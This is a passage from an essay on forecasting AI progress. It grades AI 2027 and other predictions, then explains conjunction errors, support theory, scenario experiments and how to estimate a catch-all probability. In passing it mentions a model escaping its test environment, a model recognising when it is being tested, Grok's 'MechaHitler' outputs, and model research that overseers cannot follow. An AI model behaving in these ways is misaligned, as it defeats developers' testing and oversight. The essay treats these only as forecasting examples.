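
Nardo also argues that forecasts are becoming less precise, because the 2021 story was a single path while the AI Futures Project now gives wide ranges of dates. This is weak evidence of declining precision, because AI 2027 contains far more near-term numbers than the 2021 story did and is open about how little its authors knew beyond 2026.

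### Forecasts without a story

The website AI Digest asked 421 people around the beginning of 2025 to predict AI progress by the end of the year. They gave numbers and probabilities without writing a story. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports how they did:

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
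| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% | Too high |

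Like AI 2027, the survey respondents overestimated both progress on SWE-bench Verified and public concern. Their revenue forecast was much worse than the one in AI 2027, but the survey gave them an outdated starting figure, and AI 2027 came out a few months after the survey. The respondents also mostly expected fast and dangerous AI progress, as AI 2027 did, so this is not a clean comparison between stories and other forecasts.

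Respondents made their largest benchmark error in hacking, where Mythos Preview surprised people the following spring. Some had expected the test to be hard and ignored its past trend. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores that made their models look dangerous. The median respondent also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk to "high" in 2025, which it did. Epoch mentions another study in which biology experts and superforecasters, who have excellent records in general forecasting, drastically underestimated how much AI could help with biological threats. So the errors about dangerous skills were mostly underestimates.

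Respondents who expected AI to surpass human workers by 2030 predicted 2025 about as well as those who expected it later. So a forecast's grade for 2025 can't show which view of the next decade is right.

Another set of forecasts did worse. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) grades ten short predictions made in 2025 and counts two hits, five partial hits and three misses. Those predictions were mostly about single events and were probably harder to get right than an extension of a benchmark trend, so the result doesn't show that forecasters should write stories instead.

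### What the story form added

Most of the successful numerical predictions in both of Kokotajlo's stories came, or could have come, from extrapolating trends. He took the growth in model size partly from Cotra's work, and AI 2027 says it relies heavily on straight-line extrapolation up to 2026. Someone with a spreadsheet could have made the same predictions about training costs and revenue.

The sequence from chatbots to agents came from asking, at each stage, what people would obviously do next with the technology they had. A list could have included the same steps, but writing year by year makes that question hard to avoid. Each step also depends on the one before it, since nobody would build a team of agents out of models that couldn't hold a conversation.

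Kokotajlo credits the story form most for a passage about what chatbots would say about themselves. When he reached the part where millions of people talked to chatbots, he realised that users would ask whether the chatbots had feelings. He told Collier that he only thought of this question because he was writing the scenario. He predicted that companies would train chatbots to give bland denials, that users would dislike these, and that developers would then try something more nuanced. He was partly right, since Anthropic and others now shape their chatbots' personalities in quite different ways.

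This example is the best evidence in either story that writing a narrative can turn a surprise of kind into a scenario branch. But it is the only one, the author reported it, and it concerns how people and companies react to models rather than what models can do.

Building each year on the last also produced his worst failures. Once he had assumed that AI propaganda would become powerful, censorship, backlash and separate internets followed naturally. Propaganda turned out much weaker than he expected, so the later predictions largely failed too. The detail in such a chain of predictions also makes it seem more likely than it is.

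### Famous hits and friendly graders

People remember forecasts that came true. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said of the 2021 story that "He got it all right", before listing exceptions. Alexander, who writes that blog, also co-wrote AI 2027. If 100 people had written such stories and each had a 5% chance of doing this well by luck, we would expect about five impressive ones, and we would now be discussing those.

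Many other forecasts did badly. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which it rates as mostly false. It also lists a 60% prediction that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, which none did. *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025) grades its author's own timeline, which resembles Kokotajlo's but is little known, and gives the first prediction "probably D".

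AI 2027 is a better test of Kokotajlo's method than his 2021 story because it was famous before anyone could grade it, so we can't have picked it out for its accuracy. Its record so far is good but not as striking as the earlier story's reputation, which is roughly what we would expect if he had both real skill and some luck in 2021.

The authors graded most of AI 2027 themselves, which matters most for the claims they judged in words rather than numbers. They had predicted that 2025 would bring no more incidents as extreme as the worst of 2023 and 2024, except ones that users deliberately provoked. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The authors call this a potential counterexample and leave the question open because users had partly provoked it, but a less sympathetic grader might have counted the prediction as wrong.

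Overall, though, they don't seem to have graded themselves especially generously. They published their reasons, gave themselves a harsh grade for uplift, and admitted that their correct description of how companies train models was easy because it was already true. A LessWrong reader noted that nobody can yet measure whether a model truly shares its developers' goals, so the story's claims about this may go ungraded until something goes wrong.

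### Forecasts that change what they predict

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about AI may affect its own outcome by changing what companies and governments do. Officials who read that China will race to build superintelligence may decide to race first. Or they may be alarmed enough to slow AI down, in which case the forecast will look inaccurate because its warning worked. Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote that they aimed for accuracy and that AI 2027 was not a recommendation, but they can't control how people use it. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026.

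Nobody has measured how much AI 2027 has influenced events, and Kokotajlo's co-authors would have found it hard to allow for that influence in advance. Since August 2026, they have dealt with this by forecasting only what will happen if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. This keeps a government slowdown from counting against them, but it also makes the forecasts harder to grade. If companies pause training, for example, graders will have to estimate how fast AI would have advanced without the pause.

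In July 2026 Kokotajlo, Lifland and four others published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which they describe as "The least bad plan we currently know of". Unlike *AI 2027*, it recommends a course of action, so if governments ignore it, that won't show that its authors predicted badly. Graders could still check the forecasts it relies on, such as how much a limit on computing power would slow AI down, if a government tried one.

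## Keeping a vivid story from distorting probability estimates

Each detail that a writer adds to a story such as *AI 2027* lowers the probability that the whole story will come true, or at best leaves it unchanged, because the new detail may be wrong even if everything else is right. Yet details that fit together often make a story feel more likely.

Suppose a reader gives a 30% chance that some model reaches a one-month time horizon by the end of 2027. She also thinks that, if this happens, there is a 70% chance that the developer will hand most of its engineering over to the model. The probability of both is 0.3 × 0.7 = 21%. In general,

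P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

and since the last factor can't exceed 1, A and B together can't be more likely than A alone. Psychologists call a judgement that breaks this rule the conjunction fallacy.

### The conjunction experiments

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed how easily people break the rule. They described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the feminist bank teller, even though every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

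Doctors gave a similar result when they ranked a patient's possible symptoms. On average, 91% ranked an unlikely symptom combined with a typical one above the unlikely symptom alone. The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist, which would make their answer sensible. That kind of misreading doesn't explain the doctors' rankings, because 60 of the 62 doctors whom the researchers asked had understood that the patient could have other symptoms as well.

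Other experiments in the same paper dealt with scenarios. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students, and then 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, to estimate the probability of events in 1983. Most of the congress participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Some people judged an outcome alone, and others judged the same outcome together with a possible cause. The table gives the geometric means of their answers.

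| Respondents | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Students | A North American flood drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | A Californian earthquake causes a flood that drowns over 1,000 people: 3.1% |
| Forecasting congress | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and the US and the Soviet Union suspend relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasting congress | US oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically and US consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |

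The professionals gave the longer story about diplomatic relations more than three times the probability they gave its ending alone. No one contradicted themselves, because each person saw only one version. The two groups' averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which was wrong. Analysts who read only about diplomatic relations may not have thought of Poland, in which case the others considered a real possibility that this group had missed. Tversky and Kahneman also designed their problems to produce errors, so we can't infer from the results how common such errors are in ordinary planning.

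Causal links seem to be a major reason people judge a combination of events more probable than one of those events alone. When asked about a man chosen at random from a health survey, 58% of students thought it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. The share fell to 29% when the age belonged to another, unrelated man. A plausible motive that doesn't immediately come to mind can have a similar effect, so readers may find "a company releases a dangerous model because a rival is about to release one" more likely than "a company releases a dangerous model". Forecast stories about AI consist largely of such links.

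### Multiplying the steps

One version of the software company's scenario has eight steps. A new data centre opens on time, the training run succeeds, the model reaches a one-month time horizon, and its skill carries over to work that only people can judge. The company then hands most of its engineering over to the model, research speeds up, later models arrive faster, and competitors rush to catch up. A reader might find each step likely and give it a probability of 80%. If the steps are independent, the whole story has a probability of 0.8^8, or about 17%.

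The steps in an AI story are rarely independent. Suppose AI research is equally likely to be in an easy period, when each step has a 95% chance of happening, or a hard period, when each has a 65% chance. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but the probability of all eight steps happening is now (0.95^8 + 0.65^8)/2, or about 35%. If the steps always happened or failed together, it would be 80%. Correlation can also lower the probability, for example if rapid progress made a government more likely to stop the company.

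In the same example, the eighth step has a 93% chance once the first seven have happened, because seven successes are strong evidence of an easy period. Someone who still gave it 80% would be ignoring that evidence.

Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, warns that splitting a claim into many stages can make it look far too unlikely. In "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", published in August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, about what six stages at 50% each would give. Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky's main complaint, quoted by the blogger jefftk in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), is that people forget to judge each stage assuming all the earlier ones have happened.

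Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* says that people who have read about overconfidence may be especially prone to this mistake, because they hesitate to give any stage a high probability. By late March, prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance of winning the nomination. To reach that figure, a forecaster would have needed to give him about an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90% chance of getting through the convention. *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages, since each one lowers the result.

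*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) makes the same complaint about estimates of AI takeover risk, and argues that multiplying the probabilities of the stages gives systematically low answers. The multiplication itself is valid, but the answer comes out too low if the forecaster underestimates the conditional probabilities or treats an optional stage as necessary. In the eight-step story, competitors could rush to catch up even if the data centre opened late. The 35% is therefore the probability of this exact path, and the probability of reaching the same ending by any path is higher.

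Stories can also make success look too likely. Tversky and Kahneman point out that scenarios favour an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps over one that can come about in many unlikely ways. If a developer has eight safeguards and each has an independent 5% chance of failing, there is a 34% chance that at least one will fail, even though a story in which all eight work may read smoothly.

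### How descriptions change probabilities

People's estimates also change when someone lists the ways in which an event could happen. *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) explains this by proposing that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description A has some support, s(A), which is roughly how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

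P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If A consists of two separate possibilities, A1 and A2, the theory assumes that

s(A) ≤ s(A1 or A2) ≤ s(A1) + s(A2)

So support usually grows when someone spells out the parts, and it grows further when people judge each part separately.

Suppose a reader's support is 2 for "a serious AI incident next year" and 8 for "no serious incident" (the numbers are invented). She gives an incident a 2/10, or 20%, chance. She then reads a report that lists theft of a model, a cyberattack carried out with a model, and a model escaping its test environment as possible incidents. If this list raises her support for an incident to 4, her estimate rises to 4/12, or 33%, although she has learned nothing new about the world. The new estimate isn't necessarily worse, because she may have forgotten about theft when she made the first one.

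In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues tested the theory on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford, who read the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half estimated the probabilities of two diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50% on average. The others saw three more diagnoses by name. They gave those three and the remaining "none of the above" a combined 69%, although together these covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above". The average probability of gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, was 31% in the first group and 16% in the second.

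The researchers also asked 52 doctors in Tel Aviv about a patient who had had a heart attack. Each doctor estimated the probability of one of four outcomes: death in hospital, death within a year of leaving, survival for one to ten years, or longer survival. The average estimates were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%. These add up to 164%, although exactly one of the outcomes had to happen.

When the researchers offered only two outcomes, survival and death in hospital, two groups of medical students gave average probabilities that added up to 99%. Support theory predicts that two complementary probabilities will add up to 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below that in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*. The effect of listing causes is better established. Karmarkar (2022) cites studies that found it in judgements about product failures, financial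 audits and trial verdicts.

### Tetlock's scenario experiments

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested whether scenario exercises distort political experts' probability estimates. He reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), and the economist Bryan Caplan summarised them on Econlib (2006). Tetlock asked experts to imagine various ways in which Canada might break up and various futures for the Japanese economy. Their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100% before the exercise, but the average total for Canada afterwards was 158%.

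Tetlock's explanation is that the experts moved from a vague idea, the break-up of Canada, to increasingly specific stories. In one, Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces stay with Ontario, and Alberta considers joining the United States. Concentrating on each story made it hard for the experts to keep the other possibilities in mind.

The exercise also made the experts less accurate, because they raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen. Accuracy fell most among "foxes", Tetlock's name for open-minded experts who draw on many ideas, when they judged their own subject. Elsewhere in the book, foxes predict better than "hedgehogs", who reason from one big theory, but here the hedgehogs' habit of dismissing odd possibilities protected them. Similarly, *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2001) found in earlier studies of historical reasoning that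 experts strongly committed to a theory were more likely to reject claims that history had nearly gone another way.

The loss of accuracy may not carry over to AI forecasts. Canada stayed together, so any exercise that made experts take its break-up more seriously was bound to make their forecasts worse. In the survey of AI forecasts for 2025, respondents mostly underestimated dangerous skills, so a vivid story about hacking might have moved them in the right direction. But probabilities that add up to 158% are wrong whatever happens, and a planner who used them to divide a budget would allocate more money than was available.

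### Evidence that scenarios help

Paul Schoemaker, a researcher on business decisions, found a more useful effect in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993). In his experiments, working with scenarios generally led management students to widen their confidence ranges for uncertain quantities. For example, someone who was 90% sure that the best time horizon at the end of 2027 would be between 80 and 200 hours might widen that range to 40 to 500 hours. This is usually an improvement because people tend to give ranges that are too narrow, but widening a range that was already wide enough only makes it less informative.

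Differences in how overconfident participants were to begin with may partly explain why Schoemaker's and Tetlock's results differ. In both cases, scenarios led people to take unusual outcomes more seriously, which helps those who are overconfident and harms those who aren't. Tetlock's foxes were already open-minded, so the exercise may have pushed them too far.

Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf studied a different bias, the framing effect, in *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (2013). People often choose differently when the same options are described as gains rather than losses. In the experiment, also with students, scenario planning reduced this effect. That is useful for people choosing between strategies, but it doesn't show that scenarios make their probability estimates more accurate.

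The most relevant evidence about practitioners comes from *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2015), in which Shardul Phadnis and colleagues studied experts in transport planning. Using several scenarios didn't make the experts more or less confident overall. After working with a scenario, they judged an investment more favourably if it would be useful in that scenario and less favourably if it wouldn't. They also tended to prefer more flexible investments, which is sensible when the future is uncertain. But the effect of individual scenarios on their judgment is a reason for caution, because whoever chooses the scenarios can influence which investments look good, especially to someone who reads only one.

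Forecasters can also learn to use scenarios with safeguards. In *Better forecasting*, Collins describes a project whose participants received less than an hour of training a year in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development. The scenario course taught them to examine assumptions, identify what drives events, consider best and worst cases, and make the probabilities of all the options add up to 100%. Collins calls the training a rare case in which teaching people to overcome their biases improved their judgement. Because the scenario course included the 100% rule, which Tetlock's experts broke, its results don't show that stories alone would have helped.

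In a discussion published by Edge, Tetlock still recommends imagining alternatives to counter hindsight bias, people's difficulty in remembering how little they knew before an event. He also describes newer training that teaches forecasters not to correct one error so strongly that they make the opposite one.

### The planners' reply

Scenario planners can reply that these experiments don't apply to their work, because they don't present scenarios as probable. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they object mainly to using them as the chief way to estimate probabilities.

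Scenarios used for rehearsal don't need precise probabilities, since practising for the theft of a model is useful whether the chance of theft is 2% or 20%. A company needs a better estimate when it decides how much to spend on security. Suppose better security costs $2 million and would prevent a theft that would cost $20 million. On those figures alone, the security is worth buying only if the chance of theft is above 10%. Managers who buy it because a scenario impressed them are acting as if the chance were at least that high, even if nobody has estimated it.

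Redelmeier and colleagues found that the way a case is described can change decisions. They asked 148 medical students whether they would order a brain scan for a patient with a fever and a headache. Of those whose case named only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% said yes, compared with 32% when the case also named four more serious conditions. Both versions stated that many diagnoses were possible, and neither asked for a probability. Ordering more scans may have been the better choice, but the difference came from the wording, not from new information about the patient.

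Planners also can't use this reply to defend a forecast story, which is meant as a best guess. Even for an ordinary scenario, the reply fails if planners chose the story because it seemed most plausible, or if officials use the story to argue that something is about to happen. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) notes that countless reports and war games had warned of a pandemic before COVID-19. Officials hear many such warnings and can't prepare fully for all of them, so they need at least a rough idea of which are more likely.

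### A procedure for readers and writers

Readers can protect themselves by writing down their estimates before they read the story. Suppose a planner gives a 30% chance that a model reaches a one-month time horizon by the end of 2027. After reading the eight-step story, she feels that 50% is more realistic. If she learned from the story that a large data centre was ahead of schedule, or was reminded of a route she had overlooked, she has a reason to raise her estimate. If she only read descriptions of the company's offices and its chief executive's worries, she should go back to 30%.

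The planner should then score the claims that can be separated, estimating how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened. It may help to imagine 100 cases in which the company hands its engineering over to the model, and ask in how many of them research would speed up. Tversky and Kahneman found that asking about a number of cases reduces errors. When they asked students what percentage of men had had heart attacks, and what percentage had had heart attacks and were over 55, 65% gave the second group a higher figure. Only 25% made this mistake when the question was about 100 men, and 11% when students also first estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. The planner can likewise estimate each step's overall probability before she estimates the combination. She should also ask how else important outcomes could happen.

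Next, she should write a rival story in as much detail as the original. For example, the model might reach the one-month horizon on programming tasks that a computer can check, but its skill doesn't carry over to other tasks. Customers keep finding faults that no test caught, and the company hires back the engineers it had let go. A single sentence such as "progress might be slower" would not be a fair rival, because support theory predicts that people give a detailed story too much weight against a vague alternative. Redelmeier and colleagues likewise advise doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail.

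Writing rival stories can push the total probability above 100%, as Tetlock found, so the forecaster has to finish by scaling her estimates to add up to 100%. The stories must not overlap, and the list needs an entry for everything else. Suppose she gives 35% to the original story, 45% to a story in which the skill doesn't carry over, 40% to a story in which the model misses the one-month horizon, and 20% to everything else. These add up to 140%, so she divides each by 1.4 and gets about 25%, 32%, 29% and 14%.

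Dividing removes the contradiction but keeps any bias in the proportions. Because people tend to give too little probability to possibilities that nobody has described, 14% for everything else may well be too low. She should compare the result with what she wrote down before reading, and give a reason for each large change.

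## Stating which branches cannot yet be narrated

The planner's 14% for "everything else" is the hardest of her four probabilities to judge because she has no story to compare it with. But experiments about cars that won't start provide evidence of how people estimate this kind of remainder.

### Missing branches of a fault tree

Engineers use a fault tree to list what can go wrong with a system, sorted into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) drew one for the event "a car fails to start". The full tree had seven main branches: a weak battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Some saw the full tree, while others saw a version without three branches. The second group should have put the failures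 from those three branches under "all other problems".

| Tree | Given to "all other problems" | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 7.8% | |
| Without starting system, ignition and vandalism | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Without battery, fuel system and other engine problems | 22.7% | 61.1% |

The last column is the total that people with the full tree gave to the missing branches and to "all other problems". People with the first shortened tree moved about 6 of the 39 points they should have moved to "all other problems", and people with the second moved about 15 of 53. They gave the rest to the branches they could still see.

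A warning that the list might be incomplete would probably not have helped much. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, report that people asked how complete the tree was gave about the same answer whether or not half the causes were missing.

The researchers repeated the experiment with professional mechanics averaging about 15 years' experience. The mechanics raised their estimate for "all other problems" by about half as much as they should have. Slovic and colleagues call them about as insensitive as laypeople, which seems harsh, since the laypeople made only a sixth to a little over a quarter of the needed adjustment. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study, also found that people who knew more were less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully. So expertise seems to help, but not enough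 for a planner to rely on an expert panel's estimate for "everything else".

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may not think of causes that they can't see. They may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to and file it under a visible one. Or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. The first explanation held up best, and the second added to the problem when the branches were vague. Trust in the tree's author explained none of the error. This is a reason to define branches narrowly in AI scenarios. If one branch reads "the model behaves dangerously", people will put almost any accident there and leave "everything else" nearly empty.

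The right-hand column of the table comes from other participants' guesses, which nobody compared with garage records. The results therefore show that people's estimates depend on the list, but they don't show the true share of "all other problems". The researchers also knew which branches they had removed because cars are well understood, whereas nobody has the full tree for frontier AI.

A planner can still run a version of the test on her own colleagues. Suppose half of them see her complete list and, like her, give 32% to the story in which the model's skill doesn't carry over and 14% to anything not on the list. The other half see the list without that story, so they should give about 46% to anything not on it. If they give only 20%, they have accounted for just 6 of the 32 missing percentage points, and she has good reason to distrust her own 14% as well.

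### The hypothesis that nothing on the list is true

In 1970 the physicist and philosopher Abner Shimony called this remainder the catch-all hypothesis. It covers every possibility that nobody has listed, and it causes trouble when evidence comes in. Call the listed hypotheses H1 to Hn, the catch-all Hc and the evidence E. Bayes' theorem gives the new probability of the first hypothesis as

P(H1 given E) = P(E given H1)·P(H1) / [P(E given H1)·P(H1) + … + P(E given Hn)·P(Hn) + P(E given Hc)·P(Hc)]

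A forecaster can estimate how likely the evidence would be if a listed story were true, because the story describes a world. She can't do this for the catch-all, which is a collection of worlds nobody has described. Her value for P(E given Hc) is therefore a guess, and every probability on the list depends on it.

Suppose the planner starts from her earlier estimates: 25% for the original story, 32% for the skill not carrying over, 29% for the missed horizon and 14% for everything else. A model then solves a research problem in a way that nobody can reconstruct. She thinks this had a 10% chance of happening in the original story, 5% in the second, and 2% in the third. If she guesses 5% for the catch-all, its probability stays at about 13% and the original story rises to 46%. If she guesses 50%, the catch-all jumps to 60% and the original story falls to 21%. (All these numbers are invented.)

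The planner's guess about the catch-all doesn't affect how the listed stories compare with one another. The original story ends up about 1.6 times as likely as the second in both calculations. She can therefore use evidence to judge which of her stories is most likely, even when she has little idea whether any of them is right. If an event was unlikely in every story she wrote, she should suspect that her list is incomplete before she concludes that the most likely one is true.

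She must also give the catch-all some probability at the start. If she gives it zero, the formula keeps it at zero whatever happens.

### When a new possibility appears

Suppose instead that the planner thinks of the new possibility without any evidence for it. In her original story, the company's staff could still follow the model's work, but she now realises that the model might improve its successors by methods that nobody at the company can follow. She has no new evidence, so she can't use Bayes' theorem to work out what to do.

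Decision theorists call this situation growing awareness. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) proposes that a person who discovers a new possibility should leave the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones unchanged. Ordinary Bayesian updating likewise preserves these ratios among the possibilities that remain after evidence rules others out. Karni and Vierø derive the rule from conditions on people's choices, roughly that discovering a new possibility shouldn't change how someone ranks bets on the old ones.

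If the planner gives the new branch 10%, she could revise her estimates in at least two ways:

| | Before | 10% taken from everything else | Everything else kept at 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original story | 25% | 25% | 22% |
| Skill doesn't carry over | 32% | 32% | 28% |
| Model misses the horizon | 29% | 29% | 26% |
| Research that nobody can follow | | 10% | 10% |
| Everything else | 14% | 4% | 14% |

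Both revisions keep the first three stories in the ratio 25 to 32 to 29, apart from rounding. The last column is usually the safer choice. Taking the 10% from "everything else" seems natural because the new branch was part of that category until she thought of it, but after a few such discoveries she would have nothing left for the next one. Thinking of one overlooked possibility is little evidence that few others remain, and the fault-tree results suggest that 14% was already too low.

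The rule works only if the new possibility has no bearing on the old ones. Philosophers including Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson have criticised it because becoming aware of something can change how the old possibilities compare. For example, the planner may have assumed that models improve mainly at work a computer can check. If thinking about the new branch makes her doubt this, she should also move some probability from the second story to the first. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extended the theory to cases in which a discovery rules out something that had seemed possible. A planner who realises that a model can recognise when it is being tested, for instance, may have to drop a story in which its test results perfectly predict its behaviour in use.

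*Beyond Uncertainty* (Steele and Stefánsson, 2021) discusses the puzzle of how anyone could plan for a possibility before becoming aware of it, since people don't control which possibilities they are unaware of and each discovery takes them by surprise. Yet people do seem to learn in which situations they are likely to have missed something. A lawyer who has drafted a thousand leases can be fairly sure that the next one will hold few surprises, but much less sure about her first contract for a satellite launch. Similarly, a developer has more reason to expect surprises from a new training method than from a slightly larger copy of an existing model.

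Karni and Vierø (2016) built this expectation into their theory. Their decision maker has a belief about how likely she is to discover a consequence she can't now imagine, and she gives that consequence a value even though it may not exist. She can therefore pay, without inconsistency, to protect herself against an event she can't describe. But the theory only shows how such beliefs would appear in a person's choices, not what probability she should give to such a discovery.

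### Shackle's potential surprise

The British economist G. L. S. Shackle doubted that probability was the right tool for such cases. The probabilities of rival possibilities must add up to 100%, which makes sense only if the list is complete. He proposed asking instead how surprised a person would be if something happened. This "potential surprise" is zero for an event she considers perfectly possible and highest for one she considers impossible.

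Surprise doesn't have to add up to anything. Several rival stories can all have zero surprise, and the surprise of "A or B" is simply the smaller of the two:

surprise(A or B) = min[surprise(A), surprise(B)]

A planner who rates scenarios by potential surprise can add one without having to treat the others as less plausible. The experts in Tetlock's exercise on Canada gave probabilities that totalled 158%. If they had rated potential surprise instead, they could have found all of those futures quite unsurprising without contradicting themselves.

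In 2017 James Derbyshire proposed potential surprise as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning. It suits scenarios that explore what could happen without claiming how likely it is. It is much less useful when planners must decide whether to spend money. In the earlier example, better security was worth $2 million only if the chance of theft was above 10%. A manager who would not be surprised by either a theft or a year without one still doesn't know whether to pay.

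A forecaster can't rate her surprise at an event she has never thought of, but she can ask how surprised she would be if next year's most important AI event matched none of her branches. If she wouldn't be surprised at all, but has given only 2% to everything outside those branches, she should probably raise that number.

### What to write in place of the story

Part of the remainder is a branch that the planner thinks is possible but can't describe, in which a model does research that nobody can follow. Listing it as an unnarrated branch is better than leaving it out for lack of a story or inventing a story that hides the gap. An unnarrated branch is a separate entry in which she names the branch, admits that she can't yet describe what happens in it, and explains why.

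The entry below is for her company, which is about to train the new model. The probability, dates and thresholds are invented.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Where does the story stop? | The model proposes a change to how the company trains its next model. The change works in repeated trials, but after a month of trying no researcher can explain why. |
| What missing knowledge stops it? | The method by which the model found the change. Nobody can yet check whether the explanation it gives is the one it used. |
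| What can we still say? | *Function:* the model finds changes that raise scores on tests the company already has. *Limits:* large experiments still need computing power and time, and a test can confirm an improvement only in what it measures. *People affected:* researchers who approve changes, safety staff who have to vouch for the next model, and customers who rely on both. |
| What would make it describable? | A researcher reproduces the discovery from a written account without the model's help, or a study of the model's internal workings identifies the steps and a second team confirms them. |
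| How much probability do we reserve? | 10% that the company reaches this point by the end of 2027. |
| When do we review it? | Every three months, and whenever the company finishes training a new model. |

The first answer should be an observable event. "The model becomes too clever to understand" would not qualify, because people could disagree for years about whether it had happened. The month-long limit is arbitrary, but it lets the company say on a particular day that the story has ended.

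Different kinds of missing knowledge call for different responses. Sometimes nobody has measured something, such as how well a model works on month-long projects. The writer can then usually describe the possible results and give each a branch, so she doesn't need to leave a blank. Sometimes the story depends on an invention that nobody has made, or on the strategy of a system much better at the task than the writer. She can't supply these by working harder, but she can often say what the invention or system would do, as with Levy's chess bet. And sometimes nobody has tried very hard to write the story, so the writer should note this in the entry and name someone who will.

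The planner's example is hard to narrate partly because the method hasn't been invented yet. If she could describe it, her company's researchers could follow it. But even without the method, she can see that a researcher who can't explain a change to a model also can't tell which of the model's other abilities it altered. This consequence may well matter more to safety staff than the method itself.

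The entry should also avoid assuming that people carry on as before. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives an example from the Covid pandemic. The writer had overestimated how differently countries with and without lockdowns would fare, because he had not foreseen that people would choose to stay home when hospitals filled up. In effect, he had predicted that everyone would know somebody with the virus and still go to restaurants as usual, a kind of forecast he calls incongruent. The planner would make the same mistake if she wrote that the model's research had become impossible to follow but that managers still approved it at the usual weekly meeting. They might instead refuse to use it or stop reading the reports, and she can describe both reactions without knowing how the model works.

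### How much probability to reserve

In the example, the 10% the planner reserves for outcomes outside her described stories is only her judgement. If somebody has kept records, she can compare it with two simple statistical estimates.

Laplace's rule, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, estimates the chance that something will happen on the next occasion from how often it has happened before. If it happened on k of n occasions, the estimate is

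(k + 1) / (n + 2)

As an invented example, suppose the company has kept eight earlier scenario sets that each looked one year ahead, and in two of those years the main course of events fitted none of the scenarios. The rule gives a (2 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 30%, chance that the next set will fail in the same way. Adding one to the top and two to the bottom keeps the estimate above zero even when no set has failed, so eight successes in a row would still leave a 10% chance of failure.

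If the planner adopts 30%, she could keep 10% for the research that nobody can follow and 20% for possibilities that have no name. The three stories would share the remaining 70% in their old ratio, with about 20% for the original story, 26% for the story in which the skill doesn't carry over, and 24% for the missed horizon.

The Good-Turing estimate comes from Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good, who worked together on codebreaking during the Second World War. It uses a record of events sorted into types. If the record contains N events, and N1 types have occurred exactly once, the chance that the next event will be of a type not yet in the record is roughly

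N1 / N

If a birdwatcher has seen many of the species on her list only once, there are probably others she has not seen. Suppose the planner has logged 40 notable AI events, and 6 of the event types have occurred only once (these numbers are also invented). The estimated chance that the next event will be of a new type is 6/40, or 15%.

This doesn't mean she should reserve 15%, because that figure applies to a single event. If ten notable events happen next year and each independently has a 15% chance of being new, there is an 80% chance that at least one will be. But an event can be new to the log and still appear in the scenarios, because writers may have described it before it happened. A single new event also may not take the world outside all of her stories. Laplace's rule is closer to what she needs, while the Good-Turing estimate is roughly how often to expect something she hasn't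 seen before.

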